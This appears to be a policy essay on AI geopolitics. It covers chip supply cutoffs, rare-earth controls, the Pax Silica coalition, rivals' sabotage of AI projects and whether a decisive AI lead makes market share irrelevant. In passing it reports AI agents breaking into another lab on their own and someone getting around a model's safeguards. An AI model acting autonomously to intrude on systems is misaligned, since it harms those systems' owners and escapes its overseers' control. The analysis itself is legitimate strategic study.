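Most suppliers can withhold only new chips. Chips already in data centres keep working after a cutoff, so a leader that finishes its takeoff quickly may not need more chips.

A cutoff further back in the supply chain also takes longer to have an effect. If TSMC stopped deliveries, new chips would stop arriving within weeks. If Japan stopped selling photoresist, factories would probably run out within months, because it does not keep for long. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, and the leader would notice only when TSMC needed to expand.

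Suppose the leader's stock of chips doubles every year while deliveries continue, and 5 percent of its chips fail each year once they stop. A rival starts with a fifth as many chips and keeps its own suppliers, so its stock also doubles every year. The leader loses all its deliveries on the first day of the takeoff and immediately starts building replacement factories, which takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. When the factories open, its stock starts doubling every year again. The table shows each side's stock at the end of the takeoff as a multiple of the leader's starting stock.

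| | Takeoff of 6 months | Takeoff of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, no cutoff | 1.4 | 32 |
| Leader, cutoff, factories ready in 2.5 years | 0.97 | 5.0 |
| Leader, cutoff, factories ready in 6.5 years | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Rival | 0.28 | 6.4 |

In the six-month takeoff, the leader ends up with about 30 percent fewer chips than it would have had, but still more than three times as many as its rival. If the leader's software doubled in efficiency every month, it would make up for the missing chips in about 16 days. The suppliers might also need most of the six months to realise that a takeoff had begun and agree on what to do.

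In the five-year takeoff, the leader loses its lead in chips after the cutoff. If the factories are slow to open, the rival has more chips than the leader after a little over two years. Even if they open in two and a half years, the rival finishes slightly ahead. Better software might make up for some of this, but the rival's software would be improving too.

The example exaggerates the danger in two ways. America would keep some of its supplies if one country stopped deliveries, because Intel, Micron, Samsung and TSMC have factories there. These factories would still need foreign materials and spare parts, but they could keep working for some time. China would also have trouble doubling its stock of chips every year, since it has no EUV machines and makes very little HBM.

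Data centres abroad are an exception to the rule about stock, because a host government can switch them off or seize them. The loss would be immediate but fairly small. If a tenth of the leader's chips were in the Gulf and its total stock doubled every year, losing the Gulf chips would set it back by about eight weeks. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI compute at home in 2025, so no single host could take away much of its capacity. That would change if American companies moved a large part of their compute abroad because of electricity shortages at home.

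### Is the location of the chips already settled?

Some people who expect a fast takeoff within a few years conclude that chip policy no longer matters, because new factories would come too late. By the same reasoning, a threat from a foreign supplier could not change the outcome either.

This argument works well for factories but less well for deliveries. If the stock of chips doubles every year, half of the chips running when the takeoff begins arrived in the previous 12 months. A supplier that stopped deliveries a year earlier would cut the leader's starting stock in half, and one that stopped two years earlier would cut it to a quarter. A fast takeoff therefore protects the leader from a supply cutoff only after it begins, and the leader depends on its suppliers even more in the years before.

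The argument also depends on knowing when the takeoff will start. If a government expects it in 2028 and it comes in 2034, a factory the government declined to build in 2026 could have been running for years by then.

### Designing round a missing supplier

Transformative AI might be able to replace a supplier. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research and development in semiconductors. But a replacement also has to be built and tested. If a new lithography machine would take people two years to design and three years to build and test, an AI that designed it instantly would still leave three years of work. Someone who stole ASML's drawings would also save design time, but would still have to make hundreds of thousands of parts precisely enough to work together.

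It may be easier to do without the missing product. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints each fine layer in several passes with DUV machines. According to Negele and colleagues, it makes 7-nanometre chips this way and may manage 5-nanometre ones. Rhodium Group expects it to lose more chips to defects as the features get smaller. A leader cut off from Korean memory could use chips that keep their data on the processor. The American company Cerebras already sells such chips, but it relies on TSMC to make them.

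The leader could also use software to get more work out of the chips it has. This is the quickest response because it requires no factory, but it works less well if AI research needs large experiments, as some economists believe.

AI is therefore unlikely to replace a company like ASML or TSMC during a takeoff of a few months, but it doesn't have to, because the leader's existing chips will last that long. In a takeoff of ten years, AI probably could replace such a company, particularly if robots did the construction. The leader is most vulnerable in a takeoff of about two to six years, which is long enough for losing the supply of new chips to matter but may be too short to build replacement factories.

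### China's rare-earth controls

China has tested its power as a supplier more openly than any other country. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in strong magnets. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts China's share of refining capacity at about 70 percent, but that figure is closer to most estimates of its share of mining.

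China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 in response to American chip controls. In December 2024, after President Biden tightened those controls again, it banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard industrial materials. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Companies that held little stock were affected quickly. In May 2025 Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of rare-earth magnets.

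In October 2025 Beijing added five more rare earths to the list, along with equipment for processing them and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods made outside China, as the United States had done for years with foreign chips made with American technology. A magnet maker in Germany would need a Chinese licence to sell to a customer in America if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 percent of the product's materials. Nearly all strong magnets contain one of these two metals, and China refines almost all of both. The rules also required case-by-case reviews of exports that would help to make advanced chips.

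Most of the October rules never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, and China then suspended the rules for a year. It also agreed to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. In return, Washington held back several tariffs, including an extra 100 percent tariff due to start in November. For a year, it also suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

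On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to expire, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Two weeks later, it extended the pause in its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on sales to American military users and the general licensing rules remain in force. The April 2025 licences for seven rare earths also remain in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill, in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But Beijing had extended the rare earth suspension by only two months, and on 25 November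 Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20 percent on Chinese goods.

These events show that a supplier can win concessions from the United States, even on export controls, which Washington usually treats as a matter of national security. It does not follow that China could stop an American takeoff. Rhodium Group thinks the 0.1 percent rule might be impossible to enforce widely, although China could use it against a few chosen companies. Existing machines also already have their magnets, so a cutoff would mainly delay new machines.

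The danger would be greater over several years. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop. But the chip industry uses small amounts of these metals, and a government could store several years' supply for much less than the cost of a chip factory. A leading AI power that didn't do this would give China leverage it could have avoided giving.

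### What Washington can withhold

Every important supplier depends on the United States for something too.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | What the United States could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands and Germany | EUV machines, mirrors and repairs | Parts for ASML's machines, cloud services and military protection |
| Taiwan | Advanced chips and packaging | Design software, orders and weapons |
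| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Chipmaking equipment and military protection |
| Japan | Photoresist and insulating film | Orders and military protection |
| United Arab Emirates | Data centres and electricity | Chips and AI models |
| China | Rare earths, gallium and germanium | Chipmaking equipment and its own market |

ASML shows how the two kinds of dependence work together. It has a monopoly on EUV machines, but its subsidiary Cymer makes their light sources in California. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule also lets Washington restrict foreign goods made with American technology, including most advanced chips and the machines that make them. After American pressure, the Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines to China and later restricted some DUV machines, even though China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

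These export rules can stop a supplier from selling to America's rivals, but they cannot force it to sell to America. To force a sale, Washington would have to threaten to withhold something else. Negele and colleagues think Europe relies so much on the United States for security, energy and cloud services that using ASML against America would be very risky for Europe. They describe the result as a kind of mutual deterrence.

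The threats also work at different speeds. An American cloud company could cut off a European government in an afternoon, while a Dutch refusal to ship new machines might not reduce chip production for a year or more. ASML could do harm sooner by withdrawing the engineers who maintain its machines at TSMC, though Negele and colleagues mention this as an extreme scenario that might break American export law. Washington would therefore have the advantage in a short confrontation, but the Dutch threat would become more serious if the confrontation lasted for years.

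If China were the leader, it would be much more exposed. Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from repairing restricted machines in Chinese factories. Without spare parts, the machines would gradually fail, so even existing factories need continuing supplies. China could respond by cutting off tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which foreign toolmakers need.

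Huawei reportedly made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2027 China could make enough processors for at least 1.2 million Huawei chips, and for more than 6 million if everything went well. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would probably keep Huawei's output below those figures, because the United States bans HBM sales to China and the Chinese company CXMT has yet to prove that it can mass-produce it.

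But Rhodium Group also thinks China is the only country that could come close to making every part of the chain by itself. Between mid-2024 and early 2026, sales by China's five largest makers of chipmaking equipment grew 36 percent a year, while those of the five largest foreign companies in China fell 3 percent a year. If a takeoff happens in the mid-2030s, China might therefore depend less on foreign suppliers than the United States does.

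### Pax Silica

Washington's main attempt to keep its suppliers together is Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its senior official for economic affairs. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and Germany. The European Union signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

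NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the declaration, whose signatories agree to work together on the whole supply chain, from minerals to frontier models, and to reduce "coercive dependencies", in practice mostly dependence on China. They want data centres and networks that hostile countries do not control, and they agree to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

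The last commitment matters most for the argument about market share because it links what the suppliers provide to what they can buy. But the word "endeavor" makes it a weak commitment, and Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* points out that the declaration does not seem to bind its signatories as a treaty would. It does not oblige ASML to keep shipping machines during a crisis, or Anthropic to sell the Dutch its best model.

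On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and planned working groups on five subjects:

- policies that encourage innovation
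- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure hubs for production and trade
- the security and resilience of AI

The signatories call the technology "super intelligence", the term also used in the American export programme, but according to a footnote, some of them simply mean artificial intelligence.

The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, home to ASML, Zeiss and TSMC respectively, did not sign the San Francisco text. These companies would be among the hardest to replace. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica through a separate joint statement with the United States. The Netherlands has taken part in the coalition's work from the start, but Dutch officials and companies worry that it will bring further limits on sales to China. None of the three has broken with Washington, and their companies continue to deliver. But the coalition's newest commitments come mainly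 from countries that supply memory, materials, minerals, money or electricity.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could jointly cut off outsiders. That would help the United States against China, but it would be less useful against a member that wanted to bargain with Washington. South Korea, for example, would probably not join a boycott of the Netherlands over a late delivery.

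Members have already refused some American requests. A Philippine official said in May 2026 that Washington wanted a planned industrial hub north of Manila to operate under American law, and that his government had rejected the request. Helberg denied seeking diplomatic immunity for American staff and said he wanted legal certainty for investors.

### What allies want in return

Allies supply the leader partly because they expect to share in what it makes. A Dutch government that helps America get the best chips can expect Dutch hospitals and companies to use the AI that runs on them. If the leader kept its best systems for itself, perhaps to prevent copying, its allies would be equipping a country that was pulling ahead of them and might one day be able to dictate to them. They would then have good reason to limit what they supply.

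This creates a conflict between premises 2 and 4, because premise 2 is most believable if the leader keeps its best systems off the market, while premise 4 is most believable if its suppliers are content. The leader could offer allies a compromise, such as access over the internet to models they cannot copy or inspect. Allies would get much of the benefit but would have to trust the leader not to switch the models off.

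That trust has already weakened. The Biden administration planned to limit how many advanced chips 17 of the 27 EU countries could buy, though most of them were NATO allies. The Trump administration dropped the plan. In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 for every user within days of its release, after someone found a way around its safeguards. Rhodium Group reports that the suspension angered foreign governments and companies and made open-weight models more attractive, because nobody can withdraw a model that runs on the customer's own machines.

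Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe could ask for guaranteed computing power or access to frontier models in exchange for access to its market. The EU accounts for about 17 percent of world output, so if AI spending were proportional to output, American companies that lost access to Europe would lose about a sixth of the world market. They could find this loss hard to accept if a single training run cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, as some estimates suggest. Europe would therefore have bargaining power as a customer as well as a supplier.

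America's allies arguably have no comparable alternative to the United States as a customer or protector. Taiwan's TSMC got about three quarters of its 2025 revenue from customers in North America, and China, the only other country that might buy chips on a similar scale, claims Taiwan as its territory. South Korea and Japan rely on American forces for their defence. These allies would probably keep supplying the United States even if it offered them only payment and protection.

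This reply is convincing for Taiwan but less so for the Netherlands. China would buy all the EUV machines it could get, and the main obstacle is an export ban the Dutch government adopted under American pressure. Allies can also resist without changing sides. The Dutch could process export licences slowly, South Korea could reserve more memory for its own data centres, and Japan could insist that some of the new chips go to Japanese laboratories. None of this would stop a takeoff, but it could reduce the number of chips the leader has when it begins.

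How much the leader must offer its allies depends on timing. Before a takeoff, it needs more chips every month, and allies can ask for a great deal. In a slow takeoff they would keep their bargaining power for years, but in a fast one they would have almost nothing left to withhold. They should therefore try to get guarantees early, in a form the leader cannot easily take back. Computing power on their own soil would be harder to take back than a promise.

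Even then, only some foreign customers help the leader keep its suppliers. Selling AI to the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan might help secure the supply of chips, but a contract in Brazil would do little for the supply of EUV machines. The suppliers also want access to American AI, but having access doesn't oblige them to use it. A Dutch company could be allowed to buy the best American model and still run a free Chinese one. America would then keep its supply of machines without gaining market share. But if the company depended on regular updates from its Chinese supplier, Beijing would have another way to pressure the Netherlands.

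## What rivals can do before a lead becomes decisive

A rival that expects the leader to dominate it permanently has a reason to act while it still can. It could hack the leader's laboratories, bomb its data centres or organise other countries against it. Premise 4 holds only if none of this stops the leader.

### The self-defeating race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who want America to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. If both are true, the Chinese government must see an American superintelligence project as a threat to China's existence. It would have to stop the project before completion, because afterwards it would be too weak to do so.

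An all-out nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, but China might consider a limited cyberattack or conventional missile strike. Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so Beijing might expect a restrained response. Katzke and Futerman think a country can race without serious risk of such an attack only if its rival doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can still win. They assume the rival understands the stakes, and a project this large would be hard to hide. A rival that thinks it can still win must be close behind, which means the leader could lose.

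The further ahead the leader gets, the less hope its rival has of winning and the more reason the rival has to attack. This is a problem for the argument that reaching transformative AI first makes market share irrelevant, because that argument depends on the leader being far ahead of everyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The first two rows of the table give their scores for one country, meant only to rank the outcomes by preference. The last row adds a 50 percent chance that a country racing alone is attacked and ends up with nothing.

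| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no risk of attack | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with a 50 percent risk of attack if racing alone | 2 | 2 |

Racing is always better if there is no risk of attack, but if there is, holding back is better as long as the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma* and think inspections could create the necessary trust. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, because companies such as Anthropic use versions of the same models to do AI research and to serve customers.

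### Would a nuclear power attack?

Countries have attacked rivals' weapons programmes before, but they chose rivals without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about helping. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

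Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was obviously in an intelligence explosion. The United States took a similar risk in 1962, when it risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But they also give reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless.

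The rival's choice depends on how likely it thinks domination is. Patell and Guest point out that the rival might doubt three things: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 50, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming the ones before it. They would then see a 15 percent risk of domination. An attack with a 50 percent chance of stopping the American project would cut that risk by 7.5 percentage points. If Chinese leaders thought nuclear war was as bad as domination, an attack would make sense only if it had less than a 7.5 percent chance of starting one. Missile strikes on American soil would probably carry a higher risk than that, but secret hacking might not.

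### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, propose deterrence based on such threats. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each great power would know that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so none would try. Rivals could start with spying and secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They also want countries to build their data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

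If MAIM worked, premise 4 would be false. The United States and China would both have advanced AI, neither could dominate the other, and they would go on competing for customers.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas sabotage is useful only before the leader has won. The saboteur therefore has to recognise the right moment to act. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are running chatbots or automated researchers. Even insiders with measures such as Anthropic's automation index can find it hard to judge how fast progress is.

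Supporters of MAIM can reply that a rival has other sources, including spies, former employees and the companies' own announcements. Governments could also agree to limit something easier to observe, such as the size of data centres. But a limit low enough to give early warning might also forbid ordinary commercial growth, and a leader serious about winning would stop publishing its progress.

Sabotage also has to do enough damage. A campus that uses gigawatts of electricity is almost impossible to hide, but a country can spread its chips over many sites and put some underground. It can also keep copies of a model elsewhere, since the weights fit on a portable drive. In May 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China, so China would have had to destroy four fifths of the American total to draw level.

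Destroying half of the leader's chips would set it back a year if its supply of chips doubles every year, but only about a month if its software is doubling in efficiency every month. Repeated cyberattacks might cause longer delays, though better AI would probably help the leader defend itself. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough.

Finally, the leader has to believe the threat. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded to the proposal in 2025 with "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". A Chinese threat to bomb Texas is hard to believe when America could answer with nuclear weapons. America could also sabotage Chinese laboratories in return, and might still be ahead afterwards. But a threat can deter even if it might not be carried out. Investors might hesitate to pay for a $100 billion data centre if there were even a small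 chance of it being bombed, and secret sabotage is a much more credible threat than missile strikes.

These objections limit MAIM's usefulness mostly to slow takeoffs. If takeoff took five years, a rival would have time to notice what was happening, sabotage the leader repeatedly and use each delay to catch up. In a three-month takeoff it would probably have time for only one attempt, so it might decide to attack well before takeoff, on much weaker evidence. That would make war by mistake more likely, because either side could take an accident in its own laboratory for sabotage.

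### Coalitions against the leader

Other countries might join China in resisting an American lead, but pooling their computers would not be enough. On the 2025 figures, China and all other countries combined had only a third as much AI computing power as the United States. China's partners would have to contribute something else, such as supplies they could withhold, markets they could close or, in Russia's case, a large nuclear arsenal.

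The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states form alliances against the country that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest one. This would help explain why no large military coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Japan and Germany had more to fear from other countries. If American AI frightened them more than China did, they might consider joining one, but they would give up American protection just as the United States became stronger. Many countries would probably prefer to make a deal with the likely winner.

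The strongest powers might instead cooperate. The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes a proposal for an "AI cartel", which would try to separate military from civilian uses of AI. Members could agree not to seek a decisive lead over one another while still competing for civilian customers.

### Showing restraint

The leader could also try to convince its rivals that they don't need to attack. Patell and Guest call this strategy *restraint*. The United States would show that it won't threaten other countries' survival, even if AI makes that easy. It could send *costly signals*, which either reveal its intentions or give it more to lose from aggression, and offer *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make aggression very difficult or impossible.

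A public promise is a costly signal if breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had a decisive strategic advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a country that has lost its independence cannot refuse.

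Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The government could change its rules on who uses the most powerful systems and who can start a war. Hardware might prevent an AI from having certain capabilities. Some of these measures, such as systems that automatically degrade, depend on technology that does not exist yet.

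Keeping AI in private companies would probably not be enough to reassure China. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as part of American state power.

These measures don't have to convince China completely. In the example above, if they reduced the chance of America using its advantage from 50 to 20 percent, the overall risk would fall from 15 to 6 percent. An attack would then make sense only if it had less than a 3 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if China expects to catch up.

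Some Americans would object that this concedes something to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that avoiding a war is in America's own interest, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja are less optimistic. They wrote in 2025 that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them, which is a reason to prefer deterrence.

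American restraint, like China's own nuclear weapons, would protect China's government and territory but not its companies' customers abroad.

### Do foreign customers make the leader safer?

A large customer base abroad could protect the leader, because an attack on its data centres would also harm other countries. If Indian hospitals ran on American data centres, a Chinese attack on them would harm India too, and China would have to consider India's reaction. The protection is greatest when the same chips serve customers and do research, because a rival then cannot destroy the research without cutting off the customers. If the leader does its research at a separate, secret site, as it might to prevent theft, a rival can attack that site with little harm to customers.

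Foreign customers can also make the leader more vulnerable. An American data centre in the Gulf is closer to some of America's enemies than one in Texas, and those enemies might expect a milder response if they attacked it. Customers who fear that the leader could switch off the AI systems their hospitals use may support limits on its power. A rival can also threaten to switch off any systems it has sold to the leader's allies.

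China has little stake in American AI, partly because of US export controls. Even a large stake would not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being important trading partners. An installed base is therefore more likely to win the leader sympathy from third countries than to stop a rival that fears for its survival.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). China's commerce ministry said in September that a first discussion had taken place during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.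 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

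That understanding is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says neither government has explained how it would work. It also would not stop a takeoff, since a country could keep humans in charge of every missile while automating all of its AI research. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

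The incident channel could be more useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory on their own, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick, believable explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

The two armed forces also held talks in November on crisis communication and on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China" or regime change, though it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). By Patell and Guest's standard this statement is a weak signal, because an aggressive government could say the same. Washington's new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips,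 announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, cost American companies sales and were probably a stronger signal to Beijing.

Neither government is behaving as if it expects the other to dominate it within a year or two. China has objected to the chip rules and threatened countermeasures, but it has not publicly threatened to attack American data centres or demanded a halt to frontier research as a condition of good relations. The United States still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which would be a strange risk if it thought every chip might decide which country dominated the world. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead, but he describes that lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

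This is only weak evidence about what the two governments believe. A government that planned to sabotage its rival would not announce it, and one that feared domination would still want a way to prevent accidents. Chinese leaders may also believe in a decisive strategic advantage but think they have years to catch up. Their calm in 2026 is also weak evidence of how they would react if an American company's AI visibly began to improve itself.

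## When market share would be irrelevant and when it would not

A country could become strong enough to dominate its rivals and still find their software running in most of the world's hospitals. According to premise 5, this would not matter, because such power overrides any advantage that a rival gets from its installed base. Whether that is true depends on what people expect market share to do for a country. It could matter in four ways:

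- *As a means to the breakthrough.* Customers bring in revenue, data about how people use AI, and bargaining weight with suppliers and allies.
- *As an asset that survives the breakthrough.* Customers might go on paying a supplier and following its standards after a rival has built something far better.
- *As a limit on the leader.* A rival whose systems run other countries' banks and power grids could threaten to switch them off.
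- *As insurance.* If the breakthrough comes late or decides nothing, the country with more customers has something to fall back on.

Premises 1 to 4 apply only once a country has automated AI research, so they don't affect market share's value as a means of getting there. They do rule out market share as a limit on the leader. If no rival can stop the leader, threatening to switch off a country's banks will not stop it either. As insurance, market share is useful only if one of the premises is false. A government that was certain of all four could do without that insurance, but nobody has good grounds for such certainty.

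Under a deal like the one Aschenbrenner proposes, Chinese companies could keep their foreign customers without giving China any means of resisting the United States. Premise 5 is therefore plausible as a claim about power. It is much weaker as a claim about income or about whose standards people live with, because the leader may never try to take those customers away.

Before the breakthrough, the most obvious reason to want customers is revenue, and Anthropic's revenue has passed $65 billion a year. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* that if superintelligence is coming soon, market share matters mostly because it funds AI development in the meantime. On that view, a country gains almost nothing from a large share of a market that brings in little revenue, such as free models.

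Market share also brings data and bargaining power, but these advantages are narrower. Users show developers where a system fails, though automated researchers might need this information less. Bargaining power depends on which countries the customers are in, because only a few countries supply what the leader needs to make chips.

### Why adoption might matter more

People who put adoption first can accept that AI will transform the world and still deny that having the best laboratory determines which country gains. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology through the most industries gains most, even if another country invented it. This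 spread takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. Many earlier scholars had instead explained the rise of great powers by their dominance of new industries, such as cotton or steel.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals and had many of the best scientists. Ding argues that the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another and trained many more mechanical engineers. A century later, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japanese companies sold about half of the world's semiconductors in 1988, but American firms used computers across more of the economy, and Japan never caught up.

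This history counts against premise 3, since better science did not make Germany the leading economy. It counts equally against measuring the race by sales abroad, since Japan had the market share in 1988 and still lost. Ding's theory is about adoption at home, so it supports exports only if they help the exporting country use AI better, for example because the revenue funds better products.

In a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, Dan Wang similarly wants the United States to build more power, revive manufacturing and work out how companies and workers can use AI. Otherwise, he warns, China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

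In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why adoption might stay slow. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slow process of organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have very large effects too, but over decades. They also doubt that an AI could outperform people with good tools by enough to escape human control. If they are right, a seven-month lead would make little difference to a process that takes 30 years.

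The historical argument is weaker for AI that can do an engineer's job. In Ding's cases, countries had to train people before they could spread the technology, but this kind of AI might supply the skills itself. Premise 1 could also hold even if hospitals adopt AI slowly, because it requires fast adoption only in AI laboratories, which can use a new model on the day they finish it.

David Sacks argued more directly against a runaway leader in an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. He said the leading models were getting similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. People who expected a rapid takeoff had predicted instead that the best model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Sacks also thought open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. If that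 continued, many customers would choose by price, and the largest supplier could matter more than the best one.

Sacks was right that no company had pulled away, and in 2026 the best American models still had similar scores on many tests. But this shows only that nobody had yet automated AI research. It is weak evidence about what would happen once somebody did, and Sacks wrote that the situation could change. His argument is also about companies rather than countries, and five American firms could keep overtaking one another while all of them moved further ahead of China.

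### How long would customers stay?

An installed base can last long after better technology appears. Many banks still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, because replacing a working system is expensive and a mistake could lose customers' money. Popular systems also attract trained staff and extra software, which gives new customers a reason to choose them. Equipment can be even harder to replace. When the US government wanted small phone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks, regulators estimated the cost at almost $5 billion, but Congress had set aside only $1.9 billion.

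Mowshowitz thinks AI has "remarkably little lock-in". A customer can usually replace one model with another, and the model does not have to come from the same country as the chips. AI can also do much of the work of moving to a new system.

A software project from May 2026 supports him. People download Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Anthropic's Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran about 64 copies of Claude at a time. Some copies wrote the code, and others saw only the changes and looked for mistakes.

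The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, compares the cost to one engineer's annual salary at a mid-tier American company (*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI*). On these figures, AI did the work for about a third of the cost and in about 3% of the time. Willison found that by July the new version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, though Bun had not yet made it a regular release. Willison (2026) also quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not.

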